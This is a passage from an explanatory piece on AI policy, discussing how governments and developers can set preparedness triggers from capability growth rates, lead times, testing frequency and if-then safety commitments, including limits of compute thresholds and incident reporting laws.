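With the horizon at about 40 hours, an agency that needs two years to prepare could wait if it believed the slower growth rate, but would already be late at the faster one. The trigger still relies on forecasting, but it replaces a date for advanced AI with a growth rate, a lead time and a guess about where the danger begins. That is still an improvement, because the agency can check the growth rate every few months and move the trigger, instead of waiting until 2030 to learn whether a forecast for that year was right.

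Shortening the lead time makes the agency less dependent on the forecast. If it could prepare in 6 months instead of 24, it could wait until 630 hours even at the faster rate. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues want governments to build up retraining programmes and benefit systems before job losses appear, because the legislation and administration take years. For security, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, which amounts to choosing a forecast. They justify this by arguing that being caught unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon.

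AI developers have adopted *if-then commitments*, voluntary promises to take specific safety measures if their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. A developer can make these commitments without predicting when a model will get there, but it does have to predict which test results signal danger, and it has to test often enough. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the developer tests every six months, a model just below the threshold at one test could be at more than three times the threshold by the next. An indicator can also go out of date, as California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations did when Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less.

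Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Laws in California and New York that require companies to report serious incidents help only if someone in government can act on the reports. Competition can also weaken developers' promises. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify, so a government counting on that slowdown must also forecast what Anthropic's competitors will do.
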